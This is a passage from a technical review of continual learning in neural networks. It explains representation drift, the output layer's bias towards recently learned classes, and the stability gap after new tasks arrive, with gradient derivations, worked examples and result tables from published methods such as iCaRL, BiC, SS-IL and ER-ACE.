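| Tiny ImageNet, 4,000 | 41.2 | 42.4 | 43.4 | 42.9 |

The linear map did better than rigid matching every time, and the more flexible nonlinear map brought no consistent further gain. Rigid matching still beat having no constraint, which seems to conflict with Si and Qin's result. Buffer size may explain the difference. Si and Qin stored 300 images per class, enough for replay alone to protect the old tasks, so their anchor added little and its drawbacks were obvious. Gu and colleagues stored only 5 to 20 images per class in these tests. With so few, constraining drift provides protection that replay cannot. They also measured accuracy over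 all tasks together, so better retention could outweigh poorer learning of new classes.

In *Overcoming Domain Drift in Online Continual Learning*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue for suppressing drift in online learning, where the network sees each batch only once. New data usually produce larger gradients than the few stored examples, so training pulls the old tasks' representations towards the new ones until the boundaries between them blur. Their method stores examples chosen to represent each class, trains the network to keep classes and tasks a minimum angle apart, and combines the scores of all tasks seen so far. It can also store each example's representation and penalise changes to it.

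Lyu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on four benchmarks. But much of their method works by keeping classes apart, which a network can do while its representations move, so we can't attribute the gains entirely to holding representations still. In a single pass, a penalty that anchors representations could also preserve poor ones, because the network has seen each image of a class only once when it stores the class's representation and may have learned the class badly.

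## How does the output layer become biased towards recent classes?

A shared output layer can forget old classes even when the representations beneath it do not change. Each training step on a new class raises that class's score and lowers the scores of the others, and an old class's score recovers only when its images appear in training again. The survey *Class-incremental learning* (2020) calls this task-recency bias. In *iCaRL*, Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016) trained a network on CIFAR-100 ten classes at a time without replay, and at the end the network assigned every test image to one of the last ten classes.

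### The gradient at the output layer

For an image whose correct class is $y$, the cross-entropy loss is $-z_y + \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Its derivative with respect to the score of class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c - t_c$$

where $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. Since $z_c = w_c\cdot h + b_c$, the gradients for the class's weights and bias term are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c} = (p_c - t_c)\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_c} = p_c - t_c$$

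In a batch that holds only new classes, $t_c$ is 0 for every old class. Each image therefore subtracts $\eta\,p_c h$ from the weights of every old class and $\eta\,p_c$ from its bias term, where $\eta$ is the step size. On another image, with representation $h'$, the old class's score changes by

$$-\eta\,p_c\,(h\cdot h' + 1)$$

In many networks the last activations cannot be negative, so $h\cdot h'$ cannot be negative either, and the gradient from a new-class image lowers the old class's score on every image, including images of the old class itself. *SS-IL* (Ahn, Kwak et al., 2020) traced recency bias to this gradient. It is largest just after a new class arrives, when the network still misclassifies the new images as old classes.

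### An example with three classes

Suppose a network has learned classes A and B, and then receives an image of a new class. It scores the image 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for the new class, which gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. For simplicity, suppose also that training changes only the bias terms, with a step size of 1. One training step on this image then changes them by −0.665, −0.245 and +0.910.

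Before the step, an image of class A scored 3, 0 and 1.8, so the network classified it correctly. After the step, its scores are 2.335, −0.245 and 2.710, so the network assigns it to the new class even though its representation has not changed.

The new image now scores 1.335 for A and 0.910 for its own class, so the network still misclassifies it. A bias term shifts a class's score equally on all images, so only the weights can make that score differ between the two images. With the current weights, no choice of bias terms would classify both correctly.

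### Why a small buffer leaves some of the bias

Replay mixes some old images back into training. If the same step also includes the class A image, the gradient on that image changes the bias terms for A, B and the new class by +0.260, −0.037 and −0.223, bringing the total changes to −0.405, −0.282 and +0.687. The class A image then scores 2.59 for A and 2.49 for the new class, so the network still classifies it correctly, but A's lead has shrunk from 1.2 to 0.1. Class B had no image in the batch, and its bias term ends up lower than it would have without replay.

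Over many steps, the bias terms settle where the upward and downward pushes cancel, so the average of $p_c - t_c$ is zero. At that point, the average probability the network gives to a class equals that class's share of the training images. Suppose each batch has ten images from two new classes and ten stored images from eight old classes. On average, a new class then appears five times per batch and an old class 1.25 times. For an image that could equally well belong to a new class or an old one, the best fit to these batches gives the new class a score higher by $\log 4$, or about 1.4.

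The imbalance was worse in the best-known experiments. With 2,000 stored images on CIFAR-100 and 20 classes per task, each of the 80 old classes had 25 images during the last task, while each new class had 500.

The stored images also represent their classes poorly. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, argue that a few images cover only a small part of the region their class occupies, so training can fit them closely and still give the rest of the region to new classes. This may explain what happened when Ahn and colleagues made only one of their changes, raising the share of stored images in each ImageNet batch from about 7% to 20%. Accuracy fell and the predictions stayed heavily biased towards new classes. The network may have memorised the stored images sooner.

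*LibContinual* (2025), a software library for comparing methods, describes the imbalance as a greater difficulty still in online learning.

### How much accuracy does the bias cost?

*Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) measured how often a network mistakes old classes for new ones. The network was trained on CIFAR-100 in five steps of 20 classes, with 2,000 stored images, one shared output layer and 250 passes over each step's data. After the last step, it misclassified 5,360 of the 8,000 test images from old classes, but only 314 of the 2,000 from the newest 20 classes. It assigned 4,027 of the 5,360 misclassified old images (75%) to the newest classes. If the errors had been spread evenly over the wrong classes, that share would have been about 20%.

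Many methods of this period also used distillation, which trains the network to match a saved copy's scores for the old classes, as in Learning without Forgetting. Distillation reduced confusions between old classes from 1,333 to 1,012, but the number of old images assigned to new classes rose to 4,314. The distillation loss compares old classes only with one another, so a new class can outscore them all without increasing the loss.

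Wu and colleagues measured how much of the lost accuracy was due to the output layer. They trained a network with replay and distillation, using the same division of CIFAR-100, the same number of stored images and 250 passes. They then froze everything below the output layer and retrained that layer on all the data, including images the network would normally no longer have access to. Final accuracy rose from 40.3% to 60.9%. Zhao and colleagues got 70.1% from a network of the same depth trained on all the classes together. By this rough comparison between two papers, the output layer accounted for about two-thirds of the shortfall and the representation for the rest.

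### Correcting the scores after training

Retraining on all the data is only a diagnosis, since a real learner no longer has the data. BiC, the practical method that Wu and colleagues propose, fits two numbers instead. It keeps a tenth of the stored images out of training, together with an equal number per class of new ones. After each task it freezes the network and uses these images to fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in

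$$z'_c = \alpha z_c + \beta \quad \text{for new classes}$$

leaving the old classes' scores alone. Two numbers were enough to recover most of what full retraining had. But an image held out for this purpose cannot train the representation, and with 40% of the stored images held out instead of 10%, final accuracy fell from 56.7% to 51.2%.

Zhao and colleagues found a correction that needs no held-out images. In their trained networks, the weight vectors of new classes were much longer than those of old ones, which tends to make the new classes' scores larger. Weight aligning shrinks them after each task so that the average lengths match:

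$$\hat{w}_c = \frac{\text{mean length of old weight vectors}}{\text{mean length of new weight vectors}}\; w_c$$

The table gives final accuracy in per cent for the two sets of experiments.

| Training on CIFAR-100, five steps | Wu and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 39.8 | 43.3 |
| Replay and distillation | 40.3 | 42.9 |
| Replay, distillation and the correction | 56.7 | 59.2 |

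Distillation seemed almost useless until weight aligning removed the bias. Weight aligning without distillation reached 50.8%, and adding distillation raised this by about 8 points. Distillation helps keep old classes distinct from one another, which makes little difference while a new class outscores them all.

### Changing the layer or the loss

Other methods try to prevent the bias during training. Hou, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Unified Classifier Incrementally via Rebalancing*, found longer weight vectors and larger bias terms for new classes, and designed an output layer, as part of a method known as LUCIR, that ignores both. It scores each class by the cosine of the angle between its weight vector and the representation:

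$$z_c = s\,\cos(w_c, h)$$

where $s$ is a learned scale shared by all classes. LUCIR also freezes the old classes' weight vectors, penalises changes in the direction of the representation, and adds a loss that separates each stored image from the new classes most easily confused with it.

One method was trained on 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes and then on the other 50, added in one step, with 20 stored images per class and 160 passes over the data. Its final accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 51.8% for replay with distillation and an ordinary output layer.

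Zhao and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. When they forced all weight vectors to the same length during training, final accuracy was 46.0%, compared with 59.2% when they aligned them afterwards. They suspect that restricting the output layer moves the bias into the earlier layers, where it is harder to correct. Hou and colleagues' extra constraints on the representation may have prevented this.

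Ahn and colleagues changed the loss instead. Their method, SS-IL (separated softmax), computes probabilities for a new image over the new classes only, and for a stored image over the old classes only, so new images have no direct effect on the old classes' output weights. The method also fixes the share of stored images in each batch. It applies distillation separately within each earlier task because a saved copy of the network is itself biased towards the last task it learned.

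One experment split ImageNet into ten steps of 100 classes, with 100 passes over each step's data. With 5,000 stored images, SS-IL averaged 63.5% accuracy, compared with 51.3% for BiC and 38.1% for plain replay. With 20,000 stored images, the averages were 65.2%, 60.5% and 53.5%. SS-IL's advantage was largest with the smallest buffer, where the imbalance between old and new classes is worst.

A drawback of separating the softmax is that the loss does not compare a new class with old ones until the next task. By then they all count as old, and the loss compares them using stored images.

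### The bias without any drift

All these networks changed their representations and output layers together. Lesort, George and Rish (2021), in *Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks*, isolated the output layer by freezing a pretrained network beneath it. They trained one output layer shared across tasks, with five passes over each task and no replay. On Split CIFAR-10, the last two classes still ended with longer weight vectors and larger bias terms than the rest, so the bias towards recent classes can occur without representation drift.

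Removing the bias terms did not help, and Zhao and colleagues also found that these terms made little difference. This is consistent with the gradient, because when activations are never negative, subtracting a multiple of $h$ from a class's weights lowers its score on nearly all images, much as lowering its bias term would.

Lesort and colleagues also tried masking, which blocks some of the updates. The stricter version updates only the correct class's weights, so a new image cannot lower any other class's score. It helped when new classes kept arriving, especially with a cosine layer, but hurt when every task contained the same classes. In ordinary shuffled training on Core50, a collection of 50 filmed objects, masking cut the accuracy of a standard layer from 76.3% to 27.3%, though results varied widely between runs. A classifier learns to tell classes apart by lowering the scores of wrong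 classes, which is harmful only when those scores have no chance to recover.

A milder mask updates the output weights only for classes present in the batch. Lesort and colleagues combined it with replay to train a whole network on CIFAR-10, with a buffer of 2,000 images per class. The mask raised final accuracy, most when replay was scarce.

### Classifying by the nearest mean

A learner can also avoid trained output weights at test time. In iCaRL, Rebuffi and colleagues average the representations of each class's stored images and assign a new image to the class with the closest average:

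$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{|P_c|}\sum_{x\in P_c} h(x), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\min_c \left\|h(x) - \mu_c\right\|$$

$P_c$ is the set of stored images of class $c$. The rule has no weight lengths or bias terms for training to unbalance. It also avoids much of the readout misalignment, because recomputing the averages with the current network updates them when the representation changes. A nearest-mean classifier would have lost no accuracy in the cat-and-dog swap, but it cannot help if the classes have merged in the representation.

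Rebuffi and colleagues compared it with the network's own outputs on CIFAR-100. They stored 2,000 images, made 70 passes over each group of classes and used one shared output layer. The table shows average accuracy over all steps, in per cent.

| Classes added at a time | Outputs, with distillation | Nearest mean, with distillation | Outputs, no distillation | Nearest mean, no distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
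| 2 | 36.6 | 57.0 | 57.0 | 57.6 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 64.1 | 58.1 | 59.9 |
| 50 | 68.2 | 68.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 |

The 20-point advantage in the first row is the result usually quoted for the nearest-mean rule, but it nearly disappears without distillation. When classes arrive two at a time, distillation makes the network copy its old scores 49 times in a row, and errors in those scores can build up. Much of the damage that the nearest-mean rule repaired there probably came from this copying rather than from ordinary recency bias.

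Hou and colleagues' results also suggest that the advantage of nearest-mean classification depends on a faulty output layer. For iCaRL, nearest-mean classification scored 59.1%, compared with 51.8% for the network's outputs. For their rebalanced network, the outputs scored higher, at 62.3% compared with 60.2% for nearest-mean classification.

Keeping the averages up to date in the middle of a stream takes a lot of computation. Every training step changes the representation, so an accurate prediction requires passing all the stored images through the network again. With 2,000 stored images and incoming batches of ten, refreshing the averages after every step would mean processing 200 times as many images as arrive. Refreshing them less often saves computation but leaves them out of date. iCaRL also chooses which images to store by comparing them with the average of the whole class, so it needs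 all of that class's data first. The rule has no weights to train, so the network still needs an ordinary output layer to train the representation.

If the representation is frozen, the learner can update each class's average as images arrive, in a single pass and without storing them. Lesort and colleagues found that classifiers using these averages did well on every kind of stream they tried, especially a version that also tracks how the features vary together.

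### Which corrections fit an online stream?

Most of these methods rely on the stream pausing between tasks, as the table shows.

| Correction | What it requires |
|---|---|
| BiC | A second training stage after each task, with held-out images |
| Weight aligning | A rescaling after each task, and a list of the new classes |
| LUCIR | A saved copy of the network from the end of each task, and a list of the new classes |
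| SS-IL | A saved copy of the network from the end of each task, and a list of the new classes |
| Cosine output layer alone | Nothing further |
| Loss over the classes in the batch | The labels in the batch |
| Nearest mean | Stored images, and fresh averages before each prediction |

The first four, as published, do not fit an online stream. A program could rescale the weights more often, but if classes come and go gradually, there is no clear boundary between old and new classes. *Free-Flow Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) points out that when only a few classes arrive, the average length of their weight vectors is a noisy estimate, so weight aligning may shrink them too much. Its method applies only part of the correction in such cases, but it still runs once after each training stage.

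Online learners therefore tend to use simpler changes to the loss. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) lists several, including the separated softmax and the "labels trick", which computes the softmax over only the set $B$ of classes in the current batch:

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{c\in B} e^{z_c}}$$

Absent classes then receive no gradient at the output layer. But if a batch contains only one class, the fraction equals 1, the loss is zero and the network learns nothing from it.

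*Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025) reports that freezing the output weights of absent classes removed much of the recency bias in networks trained task by task on streams where old classes sometimes returned.

### Recency bias in recent work

Masking the loss on incoming images does not protect an old class from the loss on replayed images. *Beyond Class Marginals* (2026) examined this in ER-ACE, a replay method that leaves old classes out of the loss on incoming images when they are absent from those images. An old class's bias term still falls whenever the replay batch contains other classes but not that one, as class B's did in the example. Even if every class gets an equal share of replay on average, a class can still go many batches without being replayed.

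Its solution is to replay the classes in shuffled order, so that each appears once before any appears again. With $C$ classes in the buffer and $b$ of them in each replay batch, the gap between a class's appearances is at most $2\lceil C/b\rceil - 1$ steps. For 100 classes and batches of ten, the limit is 19 steps. If each batch instead drew ten classes at random, about one gap in seven would be longer. The schedule needs no extra replay or computation.

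*DLER* (2026), another online method, trains on incoming images with cosine scores and adds ordinary scores with an adjustable weight. This is meant to control how strongly the correction acts without slowing the learner down.

In *What Must Replay Preserve?*, Deng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how much accuracy a simple shift in scores could recover in DER and DER++, which store the network's scores along with each image and train the network to reproduce them. Some of those scores belong to classes the network had not yet learned when it stored the image. Leaving those classes out of the matching greatly reduced accuracy, but adding one constant per task to the final scores recovered most of the loss. Disrupting the link between stored scores and their classes did less harm, but such constants could not undo it. In these class-incremental tests, then, recency bias explained most of the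 larger loss but not the smaller one.

*Temporal Imbalance of Positive and Negative Supervision in Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) argues that corrections to the output layer ignore bias from representation drift and treat old classes alike, although the network may have forgotten some far more than others. Wu and colleagues' experiment supports the first point, since even an output layer retrained on all the data fell about 9 points short of joint training.

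### When the output layer blocks new learning

The output layer also affects how the rest of the network learns, because every error signal passes through it on the way down. Write $g$ for the vector of errors $t_c - p_c$, and $W$ for the matrix whose rows are the weight vectors. The signal that reaches the representation is $W^{\top}g$. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, studied how this changes in language models, which have one output for every token, meaning a word or part of a word. They measure the share of the signal that gets through for a task $\mathcal{D}$:

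$$R_{\mathcal{D}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{\|W^{\top}g\|^2}{\|g\|^2}\right]$$

Suppose a task requires the network to raise one token's score and lower another's by the same amount. If the two tokens' weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, $R$ is 1. If the angle between them is 60°, $R$ is 0.5. If the vectors are identical, $R$ is 0, because the two errors cancel and the layers below receive no gradient.

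Ren and colleagues continued training a language model on about 100 million tokens of medical text. $R$ fell steadily for mathematics problems, programming and general questions, but not for medical text. Later versions of the model were also slower to learn those three tasks. Restoring the output layer to its original weights before training on them recovered part of the lost speed, and recovered more than restoring the last four layers did. The fall in $R$ and the benefit from the reset had a rank correlation of 0.83 across models, tasks and stages of training.

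This is a loss of plasticity, not forgetting, and it differs from recency bias between classes. In both cases, though, an output layer shared by all tasks adapts to recent data and does worse on other data. Ren and colleagues use the reset to test their explanation, not as a remedy, and leave open how to restore plasticity while keeping what the model has learned.

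## Why do old classes fail just after new ones arrive, even when old examples are replayed?

When new classes arrive, the network gets most of the new images wrong but still classifies the stored old ones well. The new images therefore produce large gradients and the replayed ones almost none, so the first training steps mainly fit the new data. Those steps disturb the old classes' representations and output weights, and accuracy on old classes can fall to almost nothing. The replayed images produce gradients large enough to repair some of the damage only after this disruption. This drop and partial recovery is called the stability gap.

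Researchers have looked for the cause in the representations, the timing of the gradients and the output layer, and all three contribute when new classes arrive. But accuracy on old data also drops when no class is new, and when the network can replay everything it has seen. The timing of the gradients best explains those cases.

### New images land among the old ones

Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2022), in *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, studied the first training steps after new classes arrive, using single-pass training with one output layer for all classes. Each batch had ten new images and ten replayed ones. A network that has learned cats and dogs maps them to two separate clusters. If it hasn't been trained on ships, their representations are scattered, and some fall close to the old clusters or between them. With plain replay,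 the representations of the old classes moved a long way within a few steps, rather than staying in place while the new ones moved away.

The error signal passed down through the output layer helps explain this. In the three-class example, it pushes the new image's representation in the direction $-0.665\,w_A - 0.245\,w_B + 0.910\,w_{\text{new}}$, mostly away from the output weights of class A and towards those of the new class. Training can only move this representation by changing the layers beneath the output layer, which also process images of A. If the representations of those images are similar to the new image's, they tend to move away from $w_A$ too.

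To measure the movement, Caccia and colleagues scaled each representation to length 1 and recorded how far that of a stored image $x$ moved in a single training step:

$$d_t(x) = \left\| h_{t+1}(x) - h_t(x) \right\|$$

They then tested whether the movement depends on which classes the loss compares with the new images. Their first method, ER-AML, replaces the cross-entropy loss on incoming images with one that compares representations directly:

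$$L_{\text{in}} = -\sum_i \frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p\in P_i}\log\frac{s(h_p,h_i)}{\sum_{n\in P_i\cup N_i}s(h_n,h_i)}, \qquad s(a,b)=e^{\cos(a,b)/\tau}$$

For each incoming image $i$, $P_i$ is a set of images of the same class and $N_i$ is a set of images of other classes, called negatives. The constant $\tau$ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in angle. Lowering the loss pulls $i$ towards the images in $P_i$ and pushes it away from those in $N_i$. The loss for replayed images is still cross-entropy over all classes, so the network still has an output layer to classify with.

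The negatives can come from every class, including stored images of old classes, or only from the classes in the incoming batch. The stored images' representations moved sharply at the start of each new task when negatives came from every class, but much less when they came only from the incoming classes. The table gives final accuracy and forgetting on Split CIFAR-10, both in percentage points.

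| Method | Accuracy, 20 stored per class | Accuracy, 50 per class | Forgetting, 20 per class | Forgetting, 50 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 26.7 | 36.1 | 47.1 | 37.6 |
| ER-AML, negatives from all classes | 28.5 | 41.4 | 56.7 | 35.0 |
| ER-AML, incoming negatives only | 41.9 | 48.3 | 33.6 | 25.8 |

Changing the type of loss accounted for only part of the improvement. With 20 stored images per class, nearly all of the improvement came from leaving the old classes out of the negatives.

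### Leaving old classes out of the incoming loss

The second method, ER-ACE, applies the same idea to ordinary cross-entropy. Write $L_{\text{ce}}(X, C)$ for the cross-entropy loss on a set of images $X$ when the softmax covers only the classes in $C$. The ER-ACE loss is

$$L = L_{\text{ce}}(X_{\text{in}},\, C_{\text{curr}}) + L_{\text{ce}}(X_{\text{replay}},\, C_{\text{old}}\cup C_{\text{curr}})$$

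The first term covers the incoming images and only the classes in that batch, $C_{\text{curr}}$. It compares a ship with a truck if both are in the batch, but never with a cat, so it doesn't push anything away from the cat's output weights. The second term covers the replayed images and all classes seen so far. It trains the network to tell ships from cats, but only once some ships have entered the buffer and been replayed. By then the network has begun to group the ships together. The method needs no task boundaries and no extra computation.

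The second term also distinguishes ER-ACE from SS-IL, which restricts the softmax for replayed images as well. In Caccia and colleagues' online test, SS-IL protected the old classes, but its accuracy on the current task was worse than chance because nothing in its loss compared the current classes with earlier ones. ER-ACE learned the current task reasonably well, though more slowly than plain replay.

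They ran ER-ACE and plain replay with and without data augmentation, which randomly alters training images, for example by flipping or cropping them. The table gives final accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Stored images per class | Plain replay | ER-ACE | Plain replay, augmented | ER-ACE, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.7 | 35.6 | 28.4 | 35.1 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 42.6 | 40.3 | 43.4 |
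| 100 | 38.7 | 52.2 | 49.4 | 53.7 |

More than half of the rise from 19.7% to 35.6% with the smallest buffer disappears when both methods use augmentation. With 20 images per class, the advantage shrinks from 16 points to 3. Augmentation hardly changes ER-ACE's scores, so much of plain replay's disadvantage must have come from overfitting the few stored images. ER-ACE also seems to reduce this overfitting, since after training with it, stored images of the early classes had representations closer to those of unseen images from the same classes.

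A single shuffled pass over the same data reached 62.7%. On Split CIFAR-100, with 100 stored images per class, ER-ACE reached 25.8%, while plain replay and a single shuffled pass both reached 19.8%.

#### Imbalance and gradual changes

Old classes are also rarer than new ones in each batch, which alone would favour the new classes. Caccia and colleagues removed this imbalance by replaying more images as the number of old classes grew, up to 40 for every ten new ones. SS-IL still beat plain replay, by 30.3% to 21.0% with 20 stored images per class and by 39.1% to 37.8% with 100. They conclude that SS-IL works by limiting drift rather than by correcting the imbalance. But heavier replay repeats the same few images more often, so overfitting may explain some of plain replay's poor result.

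In another test, the classes faded in and out gradually, with an average of two classes in each batch. With 20 stored images per class, ER-ACE reached 44.5% and plain replay 32.1%. Caccia and colleagues then varied the overlap from one class per batch to five. ER-ACE's advantage stayed at about ten points throughout, which suggests that it doesn't help only at sharp boundaries. At the lowest overlap, most batches contained a single class, which makes the first term of the ER-ACE loss zero. The network still did better than plain replay, even though it was learning almost entirely from its buffer.

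### Replay starts too late

De Lange and colleagues attribute the drop to the timing of large gradients from old and new classes. In their Split MiniImageNet test, accuracy on old tasks fell to an average minimum of 0.5%. The networks were trained for ten passes over each task, with 10,000 images stored for replay and one output layer for all classes.

Just before new classes arrive, the network has fitted the stored examples, so the gradient of the loss on those examples is close to zero. De Lange and colleagues measured this gradient on Split MNIST and found it very small at the start of each new task. The first updates therefore depend almost entirely on the new data. As these updates change the weights, the loss on the stored examples rises, its gradient grows, and the network relearns what it has just lost. On this account, replay preserves old knowledge at least partly by restoring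 it after the new data have damaged it.

The earlier two-weight model reproduces the whole sequence. It has fitted the old input (1, 0), with target 1, and then receives the new input (0.8, 0.6), with target 0. The step size is again 0.5, but every step now uses both inputs, so the replay is perfect.

| Steps taken | Output for the old input | Output for the new input | Loss on the old input |
|---|---|---|---|
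| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

The first step does exactly as much damage as it did without replay, because the old input's gradient is zero at that point. On the second step, the two inputs' gradients for the first weight are equal and opposite. After that, the old output slowly recovers. The model has a stability gap even though it has no hidden layer, no classes competing in an output layer and no missing data.

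Methods that penalise change have a similar weakness. The penalty in elastic weight consolidation depends on how far the weights have moved since the last task, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero at the first step. In Learning without Forgetting, the network and its saved copy start out identical, so their outputs match and the gradient is again zero. De Lange and colleagues found stability gaps with both methods on Split MNIST even when each task had its own output layer, which rules out recency bias as the cause.

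Accuracy on old tasks can also drop just after a new task begins when both tasks have the same classes. De Lange and colleagues trained a model on three tasks of rotated digits, with 1,000 stored images and one shared output layer. When they increased the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees, final average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but average minimum accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

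De Lange and colleagues also report replay results from single-pass training on class-incremental streams, unlike the results above, which were not single-pass. On Split MNIST, accuracy fell by nearly 40 points within ten steps, although forgetting measured at the ends of tasks was only 5 points. On Split CIFAR-10, the network finished with 41.8% average accuracy, but accuracy on every old task had dropped to zero at least once.

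### How much of the drop is in the output layer?

An old class can fail because its images no longer form a separate group or because the output layer misclassifies a group that is still intact. In *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024) compared these causes by classifying the same representations with both the network's output layer and a nearest-mean classifier. They trained for 100 passes over each task, so this is not online learning. They stored 2,000 images for replay in the main tests, and any image could be assigned to any class at test time.

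They measured the drop relative to the accuracy on an old task just before the switch:

$$\text{SG} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\min}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

The table gives the average relative drop in per cent. A fall from 80% to 40%, for example, is a relative drop of 50%. The last column uses class averages computed from all the training images seen so far, which a real learner would not have.

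| Stream | Output layer | Nearest mean, stored images of old classes | Nearest mean, all images seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 54.0 | 23.9 | 13.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 63.0 | 25.4 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet-100, 5 tasks | 61.6 | 29.9 | 28.8 |
| ImageNet-100, 10 tasks | 49.2 | 20.0 | 12.1 |

The nearest-mean classifier removed at least half of the drop in every case. On five-task CIFAR-100 it also raised final accuracy from 25.5% to 38.8% with all the images, and to 35.2% with only stored images of the old classes. Łapacz and colleagues conclude that the output layer is the main source of the stability gap.

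That conclusion is limited because they tested accuracy only once per pass, so they would have missed a collapse in the first few steps if the network recovered before the pass ended. The comparison also does not show that the representations stay still. A nearest-mean classifier corrects both recency bias and readout misalignment, which arises only when the representations move. Misalignment probably contributed, since the ordinary output layer remained worse than the nearest-mean classifier even when a task label restricted the choice to classes from the right task.

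Another of their experiments suggests that the layers below the output layer contribute to the drop. They trained a network pretrained on ImageNet on ten tasks of aircraft types, with ten stored images per class. Slowing the change in representations, by training the lower layers at a tenth of the output layer's learning rate, cut the relative drop from 62.2% to 27.0% with the ordinary output layer still in use. Adding a nearest-mean classifier reduced it further, to 10.4%.

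Caccia and colleagues' plots of the second CIFAR-10 task are consistent with this explanation. After 100 steps of plain replay, the output weights of the old classes were far from those classes' images. By the end of the task, the images had formed clusters again, but the weights were still misaligned with them. The disturbance starts with badly placed new images, but some of the lasting error is in the output layer.

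In Łapacz and colleagues' tests, training only the new output weights for a few passes before training the rest of the network did not reduce the drop in accuracy on old classes. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* had found that this kind of warm-up reduced forgetting, but its tasks had separate output layers, so new classes could not outscore old ones.

### The drop remains when the network replays everything

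If the gap came from having too few stored examples, storing all of them should close it. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, tested this with full replay, which keeps all past data and uses data from every task so far at each step. All their networks had a single shared output layer, and these runs made about five or ten passes over each task. Domain CIFAR-100 is a stream whose 20 broad classes stay the same while their contents change. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the minimum is the average lowest accuracy on old tasks.

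| Benchmark | 100 stored per class: minimum | Final average | Full replay: minimum | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 83.1 | 91.9 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Domain CIFAR-100 | 33.2 | 48.6 | 42.9 | 52.4 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 12.4 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 32.2 |
| Split MiniImageNet | 8.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 | 28.1 |

Full replay raised both the minimum and the final average accuracy on every benchmark, but the minimum stayed well below the average. On Rotated MNIST and Split MiniImageNet, the difference between them grew. De Lange and colleagues also saw accuracy drop on Split MNIST when they stored every image, though it fell less and recovered better than with a limited buffer. Buffer size therefore affects how far accuracy falls and how much of it returns, but a shortage of old examples is not the root cause.

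Accuracy can also drop suddenly when the data distribution doesn't change. Lee and Storkey found sudden drops in test accuracy in nearly all their experiments with random chunks, in which the mix of classes stayed the same. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy, 2025) describes similar results from 2024 by Kamath and colleagues, who used full replay and drew every task from the same distribution.

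These results limit what the other accounts can explain. Rotated digits introduce no new classes, so badly placed new classes cannot cause the drop there. ER-ACE would do little on that task, because a typical batch contains most of the digits, which makes the restricted softmax nearly the same as the ordinary one. The output layer also matters less under full replay, where Łapacz and colleagues found that the nearest-mean classifier was only slightly more stable than the ordinary output layer and had about the same average accuracy. Much of its earlier advantage must therefore have come from the shortage of old examples, which biases the output layer towards new classes. The gradient account covers all these cases, but it predicts only that the first steps will favour the new data. How much accuracy is lost depends on the representations and the output layer.

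#### A safe route that gradient descent doesn't take

Hess and colleagues think the drop is probably avoidable. It would be unavoidable if every path from weights that suit the old tasks to weights that suit all of them passed through a region of high old-task loss. But earlier work on trained networks had found straight paths between such pairs of solutions along which the old-task loss stays low.

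The model with two weights has a line of this kind. Training starts at (1, 0) and ends at (1, −4/3), so the model could get there by changing only the second weight, which would keep the old output at exactly 1 throughout. Gradient descent leaves this line because changing both weights reduces the new loss faster.

The problem might then lie in how training reaches the solution and not in the loss it minimises. Hess and colleagues tried to correct the route with gradient projection. In A-GEM, the simplest version, the program compares each proposed gradient $g$ with the gradient $g_{\text{old}}$ on stored data. If their dot product is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

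$$\bar g = g - \frac{g\cdot g_{\text{old}}}{g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{old}}}\,g_{\text{old}}$$

Adding this rule to replay did not significantly change the gap or final accuracy on any benchmark. In the model with two weights, the rule would never have applied. At the first step $g_{\text{old}}$ is zero, so there is no conflict to detect, and after that the combined gradient is at most 90 degrees from $g_{\text{old}}$.

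GEM, a stricter version with a separate constraint for each old task, raised the minimum on Rotated MNIST from 83.1% to 84.1% and the final average from 91.9% to 93.7%. But on Domain CIFAR-100 it lowered the final average from 48.6% to 23.9%, and it took about four times as long to run as plain replay. Hess and colleagues preregistered these experiments and report that the results did not support their hypotheses.

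It is also unclear whether closing the gap would improve final accuracy, since a method can evidently drop further and still finish higher. In the same experiments, DER finished Split CIFAR-100 at 26.0% and plain replay at 22.8%, although DER's average minimum accuracy was 1.4% and plain replay's was 12.4%. The comparison is rough because DER used data augmentation and plain replay did not.

### Conflicting results from single-pass training

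Hess and colleagues repeated all their benchmarks with a single pass over each task. The results on rotated digits were similar, but on the photograph benchmarks they found no clear gaps with either plain or full replay, except for a small one at the first switch on Split CIFAR-100. De Lange's and Caccia's teams had both found large drops in single-pass training on Split CIFAR-10.

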